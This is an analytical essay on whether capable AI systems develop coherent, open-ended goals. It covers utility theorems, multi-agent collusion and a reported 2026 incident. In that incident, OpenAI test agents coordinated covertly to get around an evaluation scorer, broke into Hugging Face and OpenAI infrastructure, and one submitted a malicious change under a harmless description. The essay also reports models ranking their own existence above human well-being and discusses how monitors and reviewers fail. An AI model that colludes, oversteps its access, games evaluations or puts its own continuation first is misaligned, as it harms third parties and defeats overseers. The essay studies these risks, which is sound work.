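|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the system prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Being unable to rank two careers, but also denying that they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | The fruit preferences above |
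| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the odds of A are good enough, and prefers B when they are bad enough | Refusing any risk of death, however small, for any ordinary gain |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same | Preferring tea to coffee, but a 10% chance of coffee to a 10% chance of tea |

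According to the theorem, a system that meets all four conditions acts as if it gave each outcome a score and chose the option with the highest expected score. Suppose its scores are 10 for finishing a job tonight, 6 for finishing tomorrow and 0 for never finishing. A fast method that finishes tonight 70% of the time, and otherwise ruins the job, has an expected score of 7. A slow method that is certain to finish tomorrow scores 6, so the system chooses the fast one. The system doesn't need to store these numbers, as long as its choices fit them.

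Bales traces the argument's application to AI to the researcher Steve Omohundro and to Yudkowsky. Developers put enormous effort into making AI competent, abandon the less competent versions, and increasingly use AI to help. A system that pays to trade in circles is less competent than one that doesn't, so enough of this effort should remove this and every other exploitable inconsistency, leaving a system that maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky himself makes a more careful claim. He thinks people shouldn't expect to predict any particular inconsistency in a system far more capable than they are, because strong optimisation would already have removed any that they could easily find.

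### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only describes systems that meet the four conditions. Money-pump arguments are separate, and they have to show that breaking each condition leads to a loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that nobody has shown this for completeness.

Suppose a system can't rank a cancer project against a battery project, even when either budget is increased by a pound. If it were exactly indifferent, the extra pound would decide the matter. The system starts with the cancer project plus a pound. It has no objection to swapping that for the battery project, or to then swapping the battery project for the cancer project without the pound. After both trades, it has the project it started with and one pound less.

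Thornley proposes that the system remember the options it has turned down and never accept anything it considers worse than one of them. Once it has given up the cancer project plus a pound, it refuses the cancer project alone and keeps the battery project. It avoids the sure loss without ranking the two projects.

This remains controversial. One commenter on Thornley's post replied that he needs a much stronger argument against completeness, and against other ways of building a money pump. Bales also suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how AI systems behave. This view has some merit, because a system that refuses to go back behaves a little as if it had ranked the projects. But its apparent ranking depends on which offer came first, so an observer couldn't have predicted it.

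Bales objects instead to the argument for continuity. A system that refuses every risk of some terrible outcome would pay a penny to avoid such a risk, whether it was 10% or one in a trillion. This isn't a sure loss, since the system gets a little safety for its penny, though it may be strange. This gap in the argument seems fairly minor. Bales himself says that theorists could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

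His more important objection is that capable systems may not need to be immune to money pumps. A system loses nothing from an inconsistency unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Swindlers also have easier methods, such as lying or knowing more about the market, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Developers might do better to teach the system about markets than to make its preferences consistent.

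Consistency also takes a lot of computation. Just 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million sets of three, any of which could contain a circular preference, and there are infinitely many possible gambles. Bales notes that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if a system describes the world in enough detail, though the system could approximate the result. Researchers have found that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the conditions, perhaps because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more chances to contradict itself. Company boards that decide by majority vote can also have circular preferences, yet competition hasn't eliminated such boards.

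Bales concludes that optimisation probably makes AI systems more consistent, but not fully consistent. The pressure should be strongest where inconsistency would put them at a real disadvantage. If traders exploited the fruit system every day, its developers would fix it quickly, but it might keep contradictory preferences about things that nobody trades. A fast takeoff could increase the pressure if many capable AI systems were looking for one another's weaknesses. Bales mentions that an AI system might read another's code to find them, but doesn't pursue the idea.

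### Goals that fit any behaviour

We can infer very little about what a system will do, even from perfect consistency. Drexler points out that a system satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern consistency conditions if it never acts, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and therefore can't contradict itself. A program that predicts how people would translate a sentence can be consistent and use a vast amount of knowledge without having any plans for the world, because it only turns one piece of text into another.

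In a 2018 essay, Rohin Shah made a more general version of this objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains how to construct such a function by giving the system's exact history a higher score than any other, so that whatever the system did was the best thing possible by that standard. Bales applies the same method to the fruit, the standard example of incoherence. The system's choices are coherent if it values a banana most at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, and is willing to pay for each.

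Such a utility function is obviously contrived. Restricting utility functions to simple ones, or to ones that score the final result, would be reasonable, and consistency would then rule out some behaviour. But the prediction would depend mainly on an assumption about the system's goals. Bales considers this a serious drawback, because the argument was meant to let us predict how advanced AI would behave without knowing much about it.

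In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is that real goals help us predict behaviour. For example, if we know that a chess engine is trying to win, we can predict that it will beat a beginner without knowing any of its moves in advance. A utility function built from a record of past behaviour can't help us make such predictions because it only restates that record.

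Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that there is still a pressure toward goals, even if the theorems don't guarantee them. Suppose that a delivery company's AI spends £100 to save an hour on some days, and on others accepts an hour's delay to save £20. Each pair of decisions costs the company £80 and saves no time. Somebody could describe these decisions as consistent by saying that the AI values an hour less on some days than on others, but nobody at the company would want that. They would fix the AI so that it valued time the same way every day, and it would then be better at saving both time and money.

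This seems a good answer to Shah, but a limited one. The pressure exists because the system already has something like goals, and the repairs help it pursue them more effectively without making them any larger. The delivery AI becomes better at making deliveries, and a translation program repaired in the same way uses its terms more consistently. Neither gains a reason to seek more power than its job requires.

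### Coherent goals with limits

Premise 3 requires goals to be open-ended as well as coherent, and Drexler argues that they can be coherent without being open-ended. He starts from Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Writers on AI risk usually cite this to show that a very intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that a very intelligent machine could equally have a small goal, such as translating a single sentence, and that making the machine more intelligent wouldn't make its goal any bigger.

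Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence lists five subgoals. Their value falls sharply when the final goal has limits.

| Subgoal | For a system that wants to translate as much as possible, forever | For a system that has to translate one report by five o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Every extra year means more translations | Useful until five o'clock |
| Keeping the same goal | A new goal might end the translating | Useful until five o'clock |
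| Becoming more intelligent | Worth years of effort | Worth it only if it saves more time than it takes |
| Developing better technology | Worth years of effort | Almost never worth starting |
| Acquiring resources | More computers mean more translations | Useful up to what one report needs |

A deadline isn't enough on its own to limit a goal, though. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess turns every resource it can get into chess-playing machinery. The goal covers only one game, but "best possible" puts no limit on the effort spent on it.

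A more coherent system follows a well-designed limit more reliably, but it is also more dangerous when a limit is missing. Suppose a system scores 100 points for finishing its report and has a 99% chance of success. Taking over another computer would raise that chance to 99.9%, adding 0.9 points to its expected score. If the takeover loses it no points, a perfectly coherent system, which maximizes expected utility, will do it and then look for a way to reach 99.99%. If the utility function subtracts five points for using a computer without permission, the system will leave the other computer alone. A less coherent system might leave it alone in either case.

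For bounded tasks, Drexler wants developers to penalise a system for using resources and for unintended effects on people, so that stronger optimisation would make it use less and interfere less. He compares this to engineering, where optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. He likewise expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, because abilities it didn't need would cost money. General language models have made that prediction look wrong. The penalties could still limit what such a model does, but only if developers set them correctly.

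### From long tasks to lasting aims

Developers can limit a task without limiting the aims of the model that performs it. They write the instructions and choose what to reward, but training determines what the model pursues. Longer tasks could widen any difference between the assigned task and the model's aims.

Developers might train a model on thousands of six-month research projects. In nearly every project, the model would do better if it secured computer chips early, avoided interruptions and kept its managers from cancelling the work. Training might produce a model that does these things only to finish the current project, or one that has a general goal of acquiring chips and avoiding interruption. Both could score equally well during training and would behave differently only after a project was over. A system that spends two seconds translating a sentence gets no benefit from acquiring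 chips, so training is much less likely to reward it for doing so.

Drexler has a partial answer. If hoarding takes time or money that the project could have used, it lowers the system's score, and training will tend to remove the behavior. But this works only when hoarding affects the score, and keeping idle spare chips might not. During a six-month project, it can also be hard to tell a sensible reserve from a useless one.

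He also warns against confusing rewards with goals. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model. The finished model need not have reward as a goal or even receive any, so rewarding it for profitable decisions doesn't necessarily make profit its goal. He is right that AI systems don't necessarily pursue whatever their developers reward. But this also makes time limits on rewards less reassuring, because a model that doesn't simply adopt the reward as its goal may not adopt the reward's time limit either.

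Drexler expects that a system could learn an unlimited range of limited tasks without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. People have such goals partly because of how they evolved and grew up, and AI training needn't reproduce that. But he concedes that training for flexible action in the human world carries special risks. The chatbot XiaoIce, for example, was trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible while offering emotional support. He also imagines a system with internet access trying to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid. In that example the developers set an open-ended objective themselves, and that mistake is easier to prevent than a lasting aim that nobody chose.

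These arguments show that long tasks could produce lasting aims, but not how often they would. That depends on how training works in practice.

### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models state consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed models two outcomes at a time and required them to choose the one they would prefer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and with the outcomes in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option comes first. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models of widely varying size.

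To turn the answers into scores, they assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies around an average, following a bell curve. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When the formula fits a model's answers well, a single list of scores can summarise its choices.

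The fit improved as models got larger. Larger models also gave more decisive answers that depended less on the order of the options, and they had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular fell below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that answered by flipping coins. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also report disturbing values, including cases where a model placed its own existence above human well-being.

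This consistency counts against the idea that models produce opinions at random, but it doesn't establish that they have goals in the sense that premise 3 requires. A list of cities ranked by population also contains no circular rankings, even though it has no goals. A model might rank outcomes consistently because it has learned what a certain kind of speaker would say, and never act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on preferences that models stated, rather than preferences revealed by the models' actions.

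The forced choice also hides the incomplete preferences that Thornley has in mind. A model that can't rank two outcomes must still pick one, and it may pick each half the time, just as an indifferent model would. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by making one outcome slightly better and asking again. An indifferent model should then prefer the improved outcome, while a model with no ranking should still be unable to rank them.

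### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If capable systems become coherent, their failures should too. They should go wrong in the same direction every time, as a system with the wrong goal would. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction.

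Suppose two models each write a program that has to pass two tests. One always passes the first test and always fails the second. The other passes each test half the time. Both fail half their tests overall, but the first model's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues ran most tasks at least 30 times on Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models of several sizes from the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to AI safety. On all of these tasks, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

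Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but substantially less consistent. This is good evidence that differences between questions are not the whole explanation. Telling a model to think for longer had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing inconsistency in every model except Sonnet 4.

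As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this second trend noisy. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On the hardest questions, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

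Error-incoherence can therefore rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 40 to 10 and variance falls from 20 to 10, error-incoherence rises from a third to a half, even though the model's inconsistent error has halved. The measure describes the kind of mistakes a model makes, but not how often it fails or how well it can pursue a goal.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to testing goal pursuit, the researchers trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to the target, but again their bias fell faster than their variance. They learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably, which suggests that a model can have the right objective without pursuing it steadily, at least in tiny models copying a simple procedure.

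Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more often like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal. Their measure of how consistent a model's errors are supports this only indirectly. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry may have a false belief rather than an unintended goal. Varied results can also come from a stable aim, as with a burglar who tries a different window every night.

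Rare failures are a more serious problem for this interpretation. Suppose in one run out of 1,000, a model makes a competent and determined attempt to take over the computers it runs on. The model would be entirely coherent within that run, but the attempt would count as variance across runs. A sample of 30 runs would contain no such attempt about 97% of the time.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they think there was little difference between what the developers rewarded and what the developers wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a model may pursue it more accurately as it becomes more capable. Variance would shrink, and the remaining error would come mostly from the mistaken objective. This is close to the danger in the original argument, and the researchers conclude that badly specified goals deserve more research.

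### How both results can hold

*Utility Engineering* seems to find that larger models become more coherent, while *The Hot Mess of AI* seems to find that they sometimes become less coherent. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of coherence. In the first paper, Mazeika and colleagues asked models for a one-letter answer about which outcome is better. In the second, Hägele and colleagues mostly measured whether a model gets the same result each time it works through a problem. A model could consistently prefer the same outcomes and still make different mistakes on each attempt at a problem.

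The results agree where the tasks are most alike. Choosing between two described outcomes takes no long chain of reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions. The results differ on hard problems, where a model can make many mistakes and each one can affect the next step. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance, but an AI system that acts in the world often can't average over several attempts because it can't undo its actions.

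Both experiments used models that are now well behind the leading ones. OpenAI's agents still needed human help on longer research tasks, which fits the idea that models have trouble staying on task during long work. But work that is hard for one generation of models becomes easy for a later one, and errors on easy questions became more consistent with scale. Inconsistency may therefore remain common on the hardest tasks AI can do, even as those tasks get harder. In a fast takeoff that change would be quick, so people shouldn't count on AI systems staying too disorganised to carry out a long plan.

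Neither experiment tested whether a model keeps pursuing something after its task is over, which is the clearest sign of an open-ended goal. Researchers could test this by giving a model a long assignment with a definite end and access to spare computing power, then observing what it does after it finishes.

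## When many components act as one agent

A group can keep pursuing something after each of its members has stopped. A shipping company may expand for fifty years even though none of its clerks stays that long. A collection of AI components might behave the same way, so the whole collection could have an open-ended goal even if each component is limited.

### Adding up preferences

Suppose three components have to decide how an AI company spends its spare budget. Each one scores the options out of 10.

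| Component | Chips (A) | Data (B) | Testing (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Each component's preferences are consistent, but when the components vote on two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No utility function describes this group, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. A money pump exploits this circular pattern. The outcome also depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result without changing any component's preferences. If the group starts with A against B and then puts the winner against C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, it ends up with A.

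Suppose the vote is replaced by an allocator that gives the first component's scores a weight of 40%, the second's 35% and the third's 25%. Chips then score 5.5, data 5.9 and testing 4.6. The group buys data, and its ranking of data, chips, testing is one that none of its members holds. The group is now a single maximiser. Only the rule that combines the components has changed, so inspecting them one by one wouldn't reveal the difference.

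Drexler argues that people in AI safety have too readily assumed that a system of rational agents must itself be a rational agent. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents. The weights above are arbitrary, and nothing guarantees that a 10 from one component means the same as a 10 from another. Game theory also shows that rational agents can reach a result they all like less than some alternative, as when two services each hoard shared chips because each fears the other will. A client may even want components to oppose each other, with one proposing a plan and another criticizing it. Someone who deals with several agents can also ask one of them about another, which isn't possible if they are a single agent.

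This shows that unity isn't automatic, which is all Drexler claims. He thinks a collection of services could still turn into an agent, much as evolution produced capable agents from simpler ancestors. The next question is what would push a collection in that direction.

### Why a committee might merge

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described a committee that falls between the voters and the allocator. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member objects. Nobody can run a money pump on it, because a series of trades that left the group worse off would have to hurt some member, who would refuse. But the committee has no utility function of its own, because it can't rank two options when members disagree about which is better. It therefore has the incomplete preferences that Thornley defends. Wentworth thought markets are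 like this, since they are hard to exploit but don't behave like a single trader.

Four years later, he and David Lorell argued that such a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single maximiser. Suppose one member cares about speed and the other about cost, and tomorrow they will face one of two proposals, with equal probability. The first would give the speed member 10 points and take 1 from the cost member, and the second would do the reverse. If each member keeps its veto, the committee rejects whichever proposal arrives, and both members gain nothing. If they agree today to accept either one, each can expect to gain 4.5 points. After enough such agreements, the committee acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' scores, like the allocator.

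An older theorem leads to the same conclusion. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a group and all its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

The argument from contracts is a good one for members that can foresee future decisions, negotiate and hold one another to a deal. Many AI services can't do any of this. Drexler points out that a fixed function, such as a frozen translation model, can't bargain or adjust its behaviour to suit another agent. A service also gains nothing from a concession that takes effect after its task ends.

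The developers might merge the components instead. An engineer who noticed that two components kept vetoing changes with a large net benefit would probably replace the vetoes with a single score. That would make the system more unified without any bargaining between components. But a merger only combines existing aims. If every component aims to finish one report cheaply and on time, a perfectly unified system will have the same aim, and it will stop when the report is done.

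### A plan that outlasts its planner

Shah's plan maker and plan executor do not need to bargain. When the computer scientist Wei Dai pressed him, Shah conceded that the plan itself might contain dangerous steps. He then said any power-seeking would be among the plan's subgoals rather than those of the service that wrote it.

Dai asked what would stop somebody from connecting a plan maker to an executor and giving them internet access, which would create an agent with little extra work. Drexler's argument from complexity seemed to require that this last step be hard. Shah replied that Drexler wouldn't count the result as the classic dangerous agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system toward one objective and its aim would depend on what somebody asked the plan maker to do. People could also check the plan against a model of what humans approve of. An opaque agent trained as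 a unit might have no plan to read, and it might resist attempts to change its goal.

One way to locate the long-range goal is to replace the parts. Suppose the plan maker is asked to cure cancer and writes a ten-year plan in which step 40 is to keep regulators from learning about a failed trial. Replacing the plan maker the next day changes nothing, because its work is over. The company could also replace the executor every morning, and each new one would carry out the next step. But deleting the plan stops everything, because the goal is stored in that file. Neither the plan maker nor the executor has any aim that lasts beyond its own task, yet together they would act for ten years much as a determined agent would.

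Most useful systems would also make a new plan when the old one failed. Deleting the plan then achieves little, because the executor reports a problem and the plan maker writes another plan. The goal is now in the original request and the instruction to keep planning until it is fulfilled. Together, the plan maker and executor are a goal-directed system, and if the request has no limits, they are a unified agent. Ngo's overseer would be a more capable version of this loop.

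Dai therefore seems right that bounded parts offer little protection by themselves. But Shah's point about inspection still matters, because reading and editing a few lines of written request is much easier than finding a goal among billions of weights. This advantage could disappear if the plan maker worked out that editing would prevent the original request from being fulfilled, and added a step to stop it.

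### Pulling in the same direction

In the cancer example, a person supplied the common goal. Components can also pull in one direction when nobody has given them one.

Copies of a model with the same weights tend to react to the same situation in the same way. If training has taught the model to look for loopholes when it gets stuck, every stuck copy will look for loopholes. Each copy can also predict what the others will do from what it would do in their place, so the copies can cooperate more easily even when they communicate very little.

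Similar training can have this effect on models with different weights. Two companies that both reward their models for passing automated tests may both end up with models that try to fool the tests. Drexler describes something similar in a whole economy, where competition leads firms to acquire resources and improve technology. These are two of Bostrom's instrumental subgoals, although nobody directs the economy toward them. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth toward light, and warns against mistaking them for the will of a superintelligent agent. The warning is fair, but a harmful tropism may be hard to stop because no agent is behind it, so there is no leader to remove or single goal to correct.

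Communication does more than either of these. It lets components that merely resemble one another divide up work and use one another's discoveries. It also lets a project outlast the components working on it, because a component that is about to stop can leave notes for one that has just started.

The same similarity makes copies weak checks on one another. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a program. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot. All three miss the 5% of faults in that blind spot and together catch nearly all the rest, so about 5% of faults get past them, fifty times as many as before. Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. About one fault in ten billion would get past ten independent reviewers, but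 about 5% would still get past ten who share the blind spot.

### Whether the checkers would collude

Reviewers might also cover for one another deliberately. Some writers have dismissed using very capable AI systems to watch each other because they expect them to collude. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile and that developers can choose conditions that disrupt it.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
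|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses to take part | The scheme still works | The scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to everyone | Made once, and mostly out of sight |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Everyone has it, and knows that the others do | Each system lacks much of it |

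He adds that developers already have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column. Several different systems give a better range of proposals, and varied critics find more mistakes. Frozen models that keep no memory between questions are convenient to run, and each needs only the information for its own task. If ten critics each independently had a 70% chance of going along with a deception, all ten would go along less than 3% of the time.

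Drexler also considers the worst case, in which superintelligent systems work out that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. He answers that such systems would also work out that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of catching deception, so they would see that collusion is risky. This is convincing only if the others really are different. Ten copies of one critic might all go along with a deception 70% of the time, even without agreeing to beforehand, because whatever persuades one of them persuades them all.

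Using different models for different jobs also sacrifices more quality than it seemed to in 2019. A company that uses its best general model only for proposing, and other models for criticising and checking, does those last two jobs somewhat less well.

Relying on a single honest critic can also block sound proposals. Suppose there are 20 critics and each wrongly objects to 2% of sound proposals. If one objection is enough to stop a proposal, the company will stop about a third of its sound ones. In a race with its rivals, it may require three or four objections to stop a proposal, and then one honest critic could no longer stop a deception.

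Drexler's argument also covers only systems that answer questions. Unlike those systems, many AI products are now agents that work for hours or days, keep notes and use shared tools, so they make repeated decisions and can see what other agents are doing. He has shown how developers could make collusion unlikely, but companies have to build and maintain their systems that way.

### The Hugging Face incident

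In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and many of those agents went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

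*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had records of about 1,300 agents' actions and written reasoning. This was far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

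About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. The great majority of the agents that OpenAI launched therefore never used the board. Most of the 500 or so that used it without attacking were probably inactive at the time rather than refusing. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined in, though some perhaps only briefly, so at most about 50 were present and stayed out. OpenAI quotes a few agents that called the activity unethical in their reasoning and declined to help.

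#### What the agents were after

Most of the agents on the board were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Some of those 198 may have no solution of the required kind. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the intended weakness. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their method as well as their answer. Much of their joint work went into trying to get around that check.

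Attacking Hugging Face was part of this effort. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system could assign more than one motive to each agent.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
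| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. They concluded that most agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that agents were looking up solutions. The two explanations overlap because both kinds of information would have helped an agent pass the test.

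In fact the check didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test graded only the answer, so the agents could have submitted what they had and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days working from the same false belief, which evidently spread through the message board just as their discoveries had.

#### How well they worked together

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. They took on different parts of the work, set up mailboxes, named owners for shared projects, and asked one another to hold off or veto an action. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It had taken over a file of notes from an earlier agent that had the same task but less of its computing budget left. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability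 couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work.

They noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. This may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The cooperation often broke down. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. OpenAI says the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", which seems clearly right.

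### A swarm or a single agent

The July group was only partly a unified agent. Hundreds of agents worked toward the same result and handed on their work, but that result was a way to pass a test, and each agent had its own test to pass.

Two cases show how these aims could conflict. One agent with a large computing budget left agreed to end its run early as part of an experiment that would inform the others. It reasoned that it had little to lose, because it had already seen the hidden data in a way it expected the scorer to punish. Another agent had designed a similar experiment but cancelled it when its own run was about to end, because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit to the group. Copies of the paper-clip machine would never face that choice, because no copy has its own score.

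The contracts that Wentworth and Lorell describe don't explain much of the cooperation. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades of help for help, but these made up a tiny share of the messages. Agents mostly gave information away, often when they could expect nothing back. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and it believes the habit carried over to situations where agents were supposed to work alone. If so, shared training made the agents willing to cooperate without the negotiation that rational bargainers would have needed.

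Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, since tens of thousands of agents ran in the same experiments and only about 1,200 joined the board. The comparison is imperfect, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help and so to find it. Still, without the board, each stuck agent would have had to look for a way out alone. Circumstances also made a large difference. OpenAI later found that running a model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold.

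The group's goal was more open-ended than its tasks. Two thirds of the agents in the sample showed an interest in infrastructure and passwords generally, and OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect whatever might be useful to the collective. Instrumental convergence predicts these subgoals for open-ended goals, but these agents' tasks had an end point. The subgoals may have arisen anyway because a task nobody can finish has no end point in practice, so an agent that won't give up on it can always use more access until its budget runs out.

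The budget mattered. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Nobody knows why they stopped. The group depended on agents that could stop without warning, and it could not replace them all at once. But a later set of agents found the board again and adopted the signing scheme. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

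The incident is also hard evidence on collusion. By Drexler's criteria, only the number of agents should have made cooperation difficult. The agents were nearly all alike, they acted repeatedly, and everyone on the board could read what the others posted. Most importantly, the attack didn't need every agent. An agent that refused withheld only its own labour, and the few that tried to stop the copying of private data didn't end the attack. Drexler could rightly say that the incident supports him, since OpenAI had built none of the arrangements he recommends. His opponents could also rightly say that a leading company, with every reason to be careful, had still ended up with nearly all the conditions he warns against. Collusion seems avoidable, but it isn't rare enough for developers to ignore.

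Similar systems were also poor judges of one another afterwards. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records and found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. The first AI reviewer failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that either reviewer was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

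A checker with a different role might have done better. OpenAI has systems that read its models' written reasoning and alert people to signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a monitor doesn't share the agents' task, has nothing to gain from the board and reports directly to people, much as Drexler recommends. However, this is OpenAI's own estimate, and these agents wrote down their intentions, apparently without expecting anyone to read them.

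## How much of the case for misalignment survives

Imagine four developers whose software becomes a thousand times more efficient within a year. The first builds a unified agent. The second runs many copies of one model. The third runs bounded services directed by an open-ended planner, and the fourth runs bounded services directed by people. Because all four progress at the same speed, any difference in danger comes from how they organise their AI.

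### The same speed, organised four ways

If we grant premises 4 and 5, the unified agent satisfies all five premises, and misalignment is by far the largest danger. The risk of misuse is small only because nobody can direct the system. If the developers managed to give it exactly the goal they wanted, it would serve whoever chose that goal, and most of the risk would move from misalignment to misuse.

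Many copies of one model satisfy premise 2 in the sense that they share weights. Premise 3 holds only if training has also given them a shared lasting aim. If they share only a habit, such as looking for loopholes when stuck, each copy still stops when its task or budget ends. The habit counts as misalignment because nobody wanted it, but it seems closer to the Hugging Face incident than to the paper-clip machine. Accidents become more serious because the copies make the same mistakes together. Misuse becomes easier because a thief who copies one file of weights needs only the chips to run the whole workforce.

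Services under an open-ended planner satisfy premises 2 and 3 as a group, although no single service does. Premise 4 is less certain, because the goal comes from a person's request, such as "maximise shareholder value". The owners intended that goal, but not the frauds the planner might commit to reach it. Misalignment is still a large danger, and so is misuse, since the planner would work just as hard on a request to rig an election. The danger from misalignment is smaller if people read the plans and can withdraw a service that a dangerous step needs.

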